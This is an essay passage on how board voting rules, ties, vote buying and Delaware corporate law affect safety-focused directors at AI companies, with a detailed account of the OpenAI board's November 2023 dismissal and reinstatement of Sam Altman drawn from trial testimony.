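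Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that a shared cause, such as a poor maintenance process, can disable several redundant components at once. The commission's analysts therefore don't treat a successful test of the second component as proof that the first one failed for an unrelated reason. The same caution applies to boards, because five directors who each held firm in ordinary disagreements may still give way together when most of the staff threatens to leave. Directors with different employers, sources of information and professional friends would be less exposed to any one cause, though they would still all face the company's own crises.

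Spare votes may also make each director easier to win over. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, considers an outsider who wants a committee of three to approve something that all three dislike. The outsider promises each member a payment slightly larger than the harm they would suffer, but only if that member's vote turns out to be decisive. Voting yes then leaves a member better off if their vote is decisive and no worse off if it isn't. All three therefore vote yes, so none is decisive and the outsider pays nothing. The result doesn't depend on the number of voters, so a larger committee is not necessarily harder to capture. In the published version, Dal Bó (2007) stresses that the outsider must be able to reward decisive votes differently from others.

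A chief executive is unlikely to offer directors such an elaborate bargain. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, exclude it and allow only a fixed reward for voting yes. They still find that a buyer can spend less by approaching more people than necessary. In their example, a proposal needs two votes out of three, and each member would suffer a private loss somewhere between 0 and 1 if it passed. Winning two members for certain costs 2, because each knows that their vote counts and either might have the maximum loss of 1. If the buyer approaches all three, each member compares the reward with their loss multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the outcome. That expected loss is at most 8/27, or about 0.30, so slightly more than 0.89 in total is enough to win all three.

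Louis-Sidois and Musolff mention a chief executive seeking board approval as an application of their model: directors who expect a decision to pass anyway will support it in exchange for small favours. On a board of seven with four votes needed, their result implies that the chief executive can win approval with the smallest total favours by approaching at least five directors. The model leaves out directors who care about how they vote as well as about the outcome, and a safety-focused director probably cares about both. Still, a director who expects the other five to hold firm has less reason to resist pressure. A spare vote protects against one director giving in, but somebody also has to make sure that directors don't assume their own vote is unnecessary.

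### What happens in a tie

On a committee with an even number of members, the wording of the motion can decide the outcome because it sets the *tie default*, which is what happens when the vote splits evenly. On a committee of four, three votes make a majority. Two members who oppose a release can therefore block it if it needs the committee's approval, but they cannot stop it if it goes ahead unless the committee orders a halt.

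Suppose three of the four members are safety-focused, each holds firm independently with probability 0.9, and the fourth always favours release. If the release needs majority approval, any two of the three can block it, and the chance that at least two hold firm is 97%. If a halt needs a majority, all three must hold firm, and the chance of that is 73%. With only two safety-focused members, the chance of stopping the release is 81% under the first rule and zero under the second.

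The Banzhaf index doesn't measure this difference. Under both rules, a member is pivotal when exactly two of the other three vote for the motion, which happens in three out of eight coin-toss patterns. Yet if all four members vote by coin toss, they tie 37.5% of the time, and the default then determines whether the system is released to the public. A company can therefore describe two committees as equally powerful, with the same members and the same majority rule, even though only one can stop a release when its members are evenly split.

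An approval rule also has a drawback, because two mistaken or obstructive members can hold back a safe and useful product. Requiring unanimous approval would give every member a veto. In the model by Louis-Sidois and Musolff, unanimity makes a committee as expensive as possible to capture, because no member can count on someone else to block the proposal. But it also lets the most cautious member decide every case. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a wrongly approved release would be compared with a delay. It would be absurd for most products but might be reasonable for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

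### Why votes on membership matter most

Unlike a vote on a single release, a vote on who joins the board can settle many later votes, including votes on further members.

A hypothetical nine-seat board chooses its own members. Three directors lean towards caution, three lean towards faster release, and three seats are empty. The two sides block each other's candidates until one cautious director votes to appoint a candidate from the other side whom they consider well qualified. The faction that favours faster release now has four of the seven directors, so it can fill the last two seats without help and reach six. A motion needs five votes out of nine, so the faction can lose one member on any later question and still win. By crossing over once, the cautious director has given up a vote that would have been pivotal whenever the two blocs disagreed.

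A majority of one can make itself permanent by filling vacant seats with allies. Gwern guesses that this possibility explains why OpenAI's directors could not agree on new members in 2023. A cautious majority could do the same, and a majority with the power to create seats wouldn't have to wait for vacancies.

In a vote on board membership, the winning side gains power at the expense of the losing side. Shapley's remark about voting bodies, that "the acquisition of power is the payoff", fits such a vote rather well, though Felsenthal and Machover rightly object that it misdescribes most decisions, which affect people well beyond the winners. A chief executive who wants to influence a swing director should therefore care more about one board appointment than about several releases, and a safety-focused director who is willing to compromise on a release should be much less willing to compromise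 on an appointment.

This compounding can slow or occasionally reverse if new directors vote differently from how their sponsors hoped. If an outside body or the holders of a class of stock fill certain seats, a temporary board majority cannot take them.

### Whether a swing director is a danger

When two blocs are evenly matched, an executive or investor who wants to change the outcome can concentrate promises, arguments and threats on the one director who decides it. That director may also fall ill, resign or have to stand aside because of a conflict of interest, which leaves a tie, so the default outcome stands. Even an honest and careful swing director can misread a technical report, and there is no spare vote to correct the mistake. This single point of failure is a serious objection to any board on which safety depends on one person. The objection also applies to a 4–3 safety-focused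 majority, which has four such points because losing any one of its votes would end the majority.

One response to concern about a single deciding vote is that a director in the middle can moderate both sides. Napel explains the reasoning, known as the median voter result. Suppose seven directors are deciding how long to delay a system for further testing, and their preferred delays are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 6 and 12 months. The middle director, who wants three months, can form a majority of four with the three who want longer to defeat any shorter delay, or with the three who want less to defeat any longer one. Three months is therefore the only proposal that no other can beat, so the board neither releases the system immediately nor waits a year. The director whose vote completes the majority is also the one most able to demand concessions, such as an outside evaluation before launch.

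Dal Bó cites the economist Alan Blinder's view that groups tend to avoid extremes and therefore very bad mistakes. Dal Bó then argues that this benefit may disappear if an outsider can influence the votes, since an outsider who wins every round can push a committee to one extreme. The moderating effect is therefore least reliable when someone is pressuring the directors, which is when a safety-focused board would need it most. A middle position can also be unsafe. If three months is too short to find a dangerous flaw, the median director's preference leads to an unsafe release.

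A moderate director also needs more than one option to choose from. The median voter result assumes that directors can propose any delay and vote on it, but most of the boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied considered one option at a time. If management asks for immediate release and nobody moves an amendment, a director who wants a three-month delay can only vote yes or no. Swing directors do more good if they can put their own motions on the agenda and get independent technical advice before they vote. Even then, a fifth or sixth dependable vote would protect a safety majority better than the most sensible swing director could.

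## The OpenAI board's vote of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back. Most of the participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. They disagree about some of what happened, and several had money or a reputation at stake, but their testimony is the best evidence of why the board voted as it did and why it reversed the decision.

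### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other six were Helen Toner; Tasha McCauley; Shivon Zilis; Will Hurd; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who had co-founded LinkedIn.

Three of the outsiders left within seven months. Loeber dates Hoffman's departure to January and says he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments. A commenter on Loeber's timeline cites a press report that Altman forced Hoffman out. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, a rival AI lab. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes texts about it from the court record. In October 2022 Sutskever wrote that he felt "betrayed", while Altman thought Hoffman had made a careless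 decision but was a good board member overall.

Zilis resigned on 23 March. Altman testified that he learned in 2022 that Musk was the father of her children, and he called keeping her on the board "a close call" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He kept her partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk. Hurd left on 13 July to run for president.

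These departures changed how many votes it took to dismiss Altman at a full meeting.

| Directors in office | Latest departure | Votes needed | Are four votes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 5 | No |
| 8 | Hoffman | 5 | No |
| 7 | Zilis | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Hurd | 4 | Yes |

The four directors who dismissed Altman were a majority of the six-member board, but they would not have been a majority of the earlier board of nine. Four votes became enough when Zilis left, before Hurd's departure reduced the board to six.

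Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. The same four directors would still have been a majority on a board of seven, but the seventh director might have warned Altman or persuaded one of the four to wait.

It is also uncertain how the three would have voted. Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in an earlier part of *All of the updates*. But she sent Altman a message of support after his dismissal.

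### The dispute over new directors

The board tried and failed to fill its empty seats. According to Heath, it considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. Toner testified in a deposition that Altman stalled in discussions about new directors and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. Asked whether he had caused a deadlock over adding a safety expert, she said he had contributed to it.

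Altman's candidates included Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the crisis. McCauley recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor. She thought Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict of interest.

Toner's testimony establishes that the board was deadlocked but not how each director would have voted on each candidate, so a split between three executives and three outsiders is an inference. Sutskever is especially hard to place. In 2022 he complained by text that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to "really hurt" Stability AI, a competitor that gave its models away, which suggests he didn't want OpenAI to slow down. Yet by 2023 he was thinking about Altman's removal.

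The stalemate over new directors may have hurt Altman. If the board had added one safety expert and one of his own candidates, it would have had eight members, and his opponents would have needed a fifth vote to remove him.

Altman also tried to remove one of the existing outsiders. By Toner's account, he emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, offered Poe, a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that the standard the directors had already agreed on ruled out close involvement with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora wasn't doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's role as both a customer and a director was causing confusion inside OpenAI.

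Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had not tried to solve it, and concluded that he and Brockman had been looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Her conclusion about their motive is also an inference. But the objection was not absurd, since Loeber made it independently.

Toner described another episode that made her doubt Altman's respect for the board's independence. Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while still expecting Hurd to return as a director. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this was inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. If Altman had made the donation, Hurd would have returned owing a large favour to the chief executive he was supposed to supervise.

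### Sutskever's memo

In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. A series of departures created that majority, though he could not remember who had left.

According to Toner, the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. He then spoke with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He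 wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said he kept it from Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The Verge (2026) reported Toner as saying that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati nevertheless publicly supported Altman's return.

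The memo had a serious weakness. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's account of several events without checking it with the other people involved. One allegation was that Altman had misrepresented the need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of OpenAI's main model. Sutskever said he had thought he knew what happened, but later realised that his knowledge was second-hand. In the memo he suggested other people the directors might talk to, but he didn't know whether they had done so.

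Some of the evidence was first-hand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati said in her deposition that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other.

Sutskever also had a large financial interest in OpenAI. Heath reports that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested equity when the board fired Altman, and CTech reports that he valued his stake at around $7 billion by the time of the trial. He said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it went against his financial interest. His later support for Altman was in line with that interest, although he said he had not worried about losing his equity.

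### What the directors thought Altman had withheld

McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the dismissal, as a lawyer put them to her one by one. Four of them concerned safety:

- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his statement that the safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4;
- his failure to disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without that review;
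- his claim that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need one.

She also confirmed that Altman had failed to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release and had misrepresented her opinion on whether Toner should stay on the board.

The directors had also learned by accident that Altman, supposedly an independent director, owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Other founders and investors at a dinner had asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured, and he learned of Altman's ownership when he emailed the board to find out. Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. He said he had held it temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced adverse tax consequences.

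None of this proves that Altman meant to mislead anyone. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings". But Toner testified that she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board supervise him.

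McCauley initially had some confidence in the nonprofit structure because it was meant to resist investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, paraphrases her as saying that the structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. By late 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what the chief executive told them. If those doubts were justified, asking him for more reports couldn't solve the problem.

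### Whether Altman could have removed Toner

In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and said he had supported the idea at least at one point.

Altman then told Sutskever that another director, McCauley, had suggested Toner should resign. McCauley denied saying so. If Altman's claim was false, the falsehood mattered because of the vote count.

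OpenAI's directors evidently had the power to remove one another, since they removed Altman and Brockman from the board a few weeks later. To remove Toner, Altman could probably have counted on his own vote and Brockman's, and perhaps on Sutskever's. If D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had all voted against removing her, the result would have been a 3–3 tie and Toner would have stayed.

A fourth vote would have removed Toner. If Sutskever believed that McCauley already wanted her to go, he would have thought his own vote completed a majority. Nobody has produced evidence that Altman was counting votes this way, so this explanation of his motive remains a guess.

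Toner's own vote was therefore essential to the tie. If OpenAI's rules had required her to stand aside, the outcome would have depended on how votes had to be counted.

| Rule for removal | Toner's position | Votes needed | Result with three votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of directors present | Attends and votes against | 4 of 6 | She stays |
| Majority of directors present | Attends but cannot vote | 4 of 6 | She stays |
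| Majority of directors present | Does not attend | 3 of 5 | She goes |
| Majority of votes cast | Attends but cannot vote | 3 of 5 | She goes |
| Majority of all directors in office | Any | 4 of 6 | She stays |

Under Delaware's default rules, her opponents could not have removed her with three votes as long as she came to the meeting. She and her allies could also have prevented a valid meeting by staying away, because the default quorum on a board of six is four, and the other three directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, could not have met it alone.

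Altman could also have pressed Toner to resign, which would not have required a vote. Either way, her departure would have left five directors. If Sutskever had stayed with Altman, this would have given Altman the temporary three-to-two majority that Gwern described.

Sutskever was already considering whether to fire Altman. If he had changed sides after Toner left, he, D'Angelo and McCauley would have had three of the five votes and could still have fired Altman. Toner's removal would have protected Altman only if he had quickly used his majority to add an ally. Just one would have brought the board back to six, where three votes are not enough. The same arithmetic applies to the attempt to remove D'Angelo in April. In both cases the outcome depended on Sutskever, whom people had reason to consider an Altman supporter.

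### The vote of 17 November

The board met on a Friday without Brockman. Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director. Loeber writes that they held a second meeting minutes later and removed Brockman as chair and as a director.

If five directors attended the first meeting, Delaware's default rule required only three votes, so the four who voted to remove Altman had one vote to spare, but only because Brockman was absent. With all six directors present, if one of the four had changed their mind, the vote would have tied 3–3 and Altman would have stayed in charge.

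The directors did little to test their case before they acted. *All of the updates* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) describes how Toner was questioned about this in her deposition. The board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story, examined their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

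The two removals left four directors, so three votes made a majority. Sutskever's support had made the dismissal possible, but Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could now outvote him on any question, including who should fill the empty seats.

### How the decision came undone

Murati became interim chief executive on Friday, and employees began to resign. Altman went to Brockman's house, where he tried to work out how to stabilise the company. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

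By the weekend, directors were talking to Altman about his return. Sutskever said that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner also told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. The discussions were "extremely" brief and ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

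Sutskever opposed merging with Anthropic and remembered Toner as the idea's strongest supporter, though he wasn't sure that anyone had argued for it outright. Toner testified that the merger was worth considering among a set of difficult options. The board also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive.

In one meeting after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if he didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This could be true in some circumstances, because the nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity. Sutskever agreed that he could imagine extreme cases, but he thought it was definitely not true in November 2023.

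On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research group.

The staff letter followed on Monday. Its signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees eventually signed it.

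Sutskever signed too. He explained at the trial that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He gave the same reason in his deposition, where he also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. That was a serious misjudgement by someone who worked with them every day. Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that Sutskever had signed, so Microsoft knew the board was divided.

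The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman came back to help run the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI announced that he would serve with Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers on an initial board of three. Microsoft, which had invested without getting a board seat, gained a non-voting observer on the board.

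Altman's win was partial. Neither he nor Brockman got a seat on the initial board, and Taylor and Summers would oversee an outside review of what had happened. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, a journalist who investigated the episode, says the departing directors had demanded this review as a condition of leaving.

On the new board, Taylor and Summers could outvote D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Taylor became chair after months of deadlock over appointments. Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis, and McCauley doubted that he could be impartial about Altman. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on AI safety, testified that the new members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

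### What each side could threaten

No outsider could remove the directors. The three independent directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides, and they could legally have refused to resign. They gave way because other people controlled things that OpenAI needed to keep operating.

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make researchers work for his successor, and without them OpenAI would have had little capacity to pursue its mission. A threat to leave by a few dozen employees would have been manageable, but nearly the whole staff made it at once, and hiring replacements for them all was not realistic.

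Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable because it gave them somewhere to go together. They still had a financial reason to hesitate, because a mass departure could make their OpenAI equity worthless. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, therefore discussed with Altman and Nadella how much it would cost to compensate them for that equity. According to Heath, the figure was $25 billion without Sutskever's shares and $29 billion with them.

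Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models. Nadella described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them", referring to computing, products built on OpenAI's models and the interface through which customers used them. He testified that he wanted to reassure customers that everything would not collapse if OpenAI did. Zilis found the remark "terrifying" because it suggested to her that Microsoft had complete control.

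Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that Microsoft's 2023 agreement gave it rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except artificial general intelligence. If that is accurate, Microsoft could have hired the staff and continued much of their work with the existing technology. The directors would still have controlled OpenAI but not the research, and the same people might well have built the same systems at a company with no nonprofit board above it. This was probably the strongest safety reason to settle.

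Other investors had fewer options. They had no votes, but they could refuse to invest more or to complete a planned purchase of employees' shares. Cancelling that purchase would have hurt the staff before the directors, indirectly adding to the pressure on the board.

Altman could refuse to return or start a competitor. Nadella testified that he had found talk of a new company "very concerning" and wanted to keep the team together one way or another. Altman said that he could have had an easier life at Microsoft but cared about OpenAI's mission and people.

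Toner, one of the directors, said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

The directors' bargaining power came from the legal control they still held. Only they could reinstate Altman and appoint an agreed new board without a long fight. This helps explain why they could insist on a review and keep one of their members on the board, but they had no way to make the dismissal last.

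### Explanations for the dismissal

The Musk trial produced sworn testimony about the board but no ruling on whose account of Altman's firing was correct. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, not whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

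Toner told the court that Altman's dismissal had no single cause, only "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Many people understood the dismissal as a dispute over safety, and four of McCauley's six incidents support that reading. She thought the nonprofit's oversight was weakening just when "the stakes" for safety were about to rise. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. Neither described a vote to stop a particular system because it was too dangerous.

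The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship between Altman and the board and a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

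A summary is weaker evidence than a full report. Farrow pointed out that WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages. Zilis testified that the public never learned what had really happened. The new board oversaw the review while working with the chief executive under investigation, but Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

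The explanations based on safety and trust can both be true. If a chief executive gives his directors a false account of a safety review, they lose a reason to trust him and a way of knowing whether the system is safe. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. His opinion assumed that the lawyers' version of the facts was true. On balance, the testimony suggests that the directors lost trust in Altman partly over safety reviews, and dismissed him because they could no longer supervise him. The evidence doesn't show that they were voting on whether to slow down AI development.

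Criticism of the board's procedure has the most support from people on both sides. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in "board matters". Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, said the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". These criticisms better explain why the decision failed than why the directors made it.

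The directors may have thought that a better process was too risky. If Altman had found out, won back one of their four votes and come to the meeting with Brockman, the motion would have failed in a 3–3 tie. A hearing or a round of interviews would have given him time to try, and Sutskever clearly expected he would. Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the directors had all expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he suspected anything, so they were careful about whom they told. They could still have asked an outside lawyer to check the memo in confidence, and perhaps to speak to Murati, before they relied on it.

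## How directors are removed and what can protect them

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left OpenAI's board in November 2023 as part of a settlement, without anyone voting them off. Opponents of a safety-focused director can also let the director's term run out, or leave the director on the board but make their vote count for little. Most protections block only one or two of these routes.

### Losing the seat

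Stockholders can usually remove a director at any time and for any reason, but the other directors cannot, at least in a Delaware company with stock. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the Court of Chancery repeated this rule and struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink the board. Shrinking a board can force out sitting directors without a removal vote. A nonprofit's rules can differ, and the directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to remove Altman and Brockman from it.

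A director can also be replaced more quietly, by not being re-elected. Unless a company staggers its directors' terms, every seat comes up for election each year, and whoever controls the election can choose someone else without giving a reason. Under the Delaware Code, directors stay in office until their successors take over, so postponing an election keeps them in place, but only temporarily.

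No legal rule can prevent a negotiated resignation, since any director may resign at any time. Whoever wants the director out needs something to offer or threaten, as OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had in 2023. A company can also ask for the resignation in advance. Delaware allows a resignation letter that takes effect when a stated event occurs, and the letter can be irrevocable if it takes effect when the director fails to receive a specified vote for re-election.

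### Keeping the seat but losing its power

*Board packing* means adding seats to outvote existing directors without removing them. Both sides tried it in the dispute that led to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc.* (2003). Liquid Audio, a digital music company, had five directors. MM Companies, part of a group with just over 7% of the stock, wanted to take over the company. Two seats were due for election in 2002, and MM nominated candidates for both. It also asked the stockholders to create four more seats and fill them with its nominees, which would have given it six of the nine directors at a single meeting.

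By August it was clear that MM would win the two existing seats. The board then added two seats and filled them with its own choices. The incumbents had feared that some of their colleagues would resign rather than serve with MM's nominees. One resignation would have left the board tied two to two, and two would have given MM a majority. With the extra directors, the incumbents' side would start with five of the seven seats. The stockholders elected MM's two candidates but rejected its plan for four more seats.

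The Delaware Supreme Court reversed a trial court decision that had let the board's expansion stand, because the directors had acted mainly to weaken the effect of a contested election and had shown no "compelling justification." But the court did not question a board's general power to add seats and fill them. The ruling would protect two safety-focused directors much less if a majority packed the board to dilute their votes when no election was in dispute.

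A majority can also move the decision to a body the director isn't on. The board can give its powers over releases to a committee, and the committee can usually pass them on to a subcommittee of its own members. On a safety committee of three, two members could vote to hand release decisions to a subcommittee of themselves. The third would still be on the safety committee but would no longer have a vote on releases. The company's rules can forbid this, but someone has to anticipate it.

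Finally, a company can remove a director's protection by amending its certificate of incorporation. In *Roven v. Cotter*, a 1988 Delaware case, Roven had won a three-year term on the board of a company called Citadel in May 1987. Because Citadel staggered its directors' terms, stockholders could remove him only for cause. The board recommended that they abolish the staggered terms and allow removal without cause, and Roven sued to stop the change. He argued that the recommendation was invalid because the certificate did not yet allow such removals. This argument is hard to win because the statute protects directors with staggered terms only if the certificate doesn't provide otherwise.

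### Four protected directors on a growing board

Suppose a board of seven has four safety-focused directors whom nobody can remove, and the other three directors want to release a system. The company then adds seats and fills them with people who agree with the three. If everyone attends and votes, the result is as follows:

| Seats added | Board size | Votes needed | Can the four order a halt? | Can the four refuse approval? |
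|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | No | No |

After two directors are added to a board of seven, the four safety-focused directors hold four of nine seats. They remain in office but can no longer block a decision on their own. If a release goes ahead unless the board orders a halt, adding one director is enough to remove their control, because four votes out of eight are not a majority.

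The four are unlikely to vote for this themselves, and while they are a majority of the directors in office, they can fill any new seats. The danger is that stockholders might create the seats and elect people to them, as MM proposed, or that one of the four might change sides for a single vote.

A *fixed board size* closes this route. Companies normally set the number of directors in or under their bylaws, but if the certificate fixes the number, Delaware law allows a change only by amending the certificate. Stockholders cannot easily do that alone. MM, for example, had to ask Liquid Audio's directors to endorse its proposed certificate amendments and submit them to a vote. Four directors on a board of seven could therefore refuse to propose an amendment.

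But if one of the four wavers, the board can send an amendment to the stockholders, who may well approve it. The fixed size needs an *amendment lock*, a rule that nobody can change it without the consent of someone outside the temporary majority. That could be a large supermajority of stockholders or the people who appoint the protected directors. The lock also has to cover its own wording. Ideally, it would cover the rules on committees too, because a board of fixed size can still move a decision to a committee.

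A board of fixed size cannot add a director with badly needed expertise, even when everybody wants one. A company can avoid this by protecting a proportion of the seats instead of a number. If the certificate lets one class of stock elect a majority of the board, whatever its size, adding seats doesn't dilute the voting power of that class's directors. The certificate could also give each of the four directors two votes. They would then start with eight of the eleven votes and keep their majority until opponents had added a fifth seat.

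All of these tools come from general corporate law and long predate the debate about AI companies. So do the next few.

### Protecting directors from dismissal and non-renewal

Many companies have tried to limit stockholders to *removal for cause* by writing this into their certificates. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) describes how investors in dispute with VAALCO Energy's board challenged one of these clauses. The Court of Chancery ruled for the investors in December 2015, holding that such a clause is invalid unless the company has staggered terms or cumulative voting (Richards, Layton & Finger, *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, 2016). The law firm Rutan & Tucker (2017) put the number of public Delaware companies with an invalid clause at about 175.

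An AI company with ordinary annual elections therefore can't protect a safety-focused director from its stockholders just by promising that directors will be removed only for cause. Where that rule is valid, it prevents open dismissal over a disagreement, but opponents can still decline to re-elect the director or add new directors to outvote them. They may also look for something they can call cause, as Toner thought Altman had done with D'Angelo's conflict of interest.

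Under cumulative voting, stockholders cannot remove one director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director. On a board of seven, holders of just over an eighth of the votes can therefore elect one director and keep that director in office, but they cannot stop the company from adding seats.

*Staggered terms* divide a board into up to three groups, one of which is elected each year. A challenger normally needs two annual elections to win a majority. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) explains why this deters hostile takeovers. A target's board can use a "poison pill", a stockholder rights plan that makes an unwanted purchase prohibitively expensive, and few bidders will keep an offer open for the 13 months that can pass between annual meetings.

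Staggered terms give directors time, but each director can still lose their seat when their term ends. Liquid Audio had staggered terms, but MM's plan to add seats would still have given MM a majority in one meeting. Staggering also protects the whole board, including directors who don't care about safety. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL.com, Anthropic plans to adopt staggered terms after most of its co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone.

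Only the holders of a particular class of stock can elect the director in a *class-elected seat* or remove that director without cause. This protects the director better than staggered terms do against other investors who dislike the director's votes, because those investors can't replace the director at the next election. The director still depends on whoever holds the class, which may be a founder. Other stockholders may still be able to remove the director for cause, because the statute's special rule for class-elected directors covers only removal without cause.

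The class can instead belong to an *outside appointer*, a body with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's trust has this power over a majority of the company's board. Forcing a director to resign then achieves less, because the appointer can fill the seat with someone of similar views. OpenAI had no outside appointer in 2023. However, opponents can try to influence the appointer instead. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to Morley and colleagues, so a change of opinion among the trustees could soon affect the board. An appointer may also give in to the same threats as the directors if the company appears to be collapsing.

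### Protecting the rules themselves

A *supermajority rule* requires more than a simple majority of votes to make a change. A company might use one to make directors harder to remove, but Delaware law lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove them. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* examines how a Delaware court later extended the literal reading it had used in VAALCO's case. Under such a reading, a bylaw that requires two thirds of the vote to remove an ordinary director looks doubtful.

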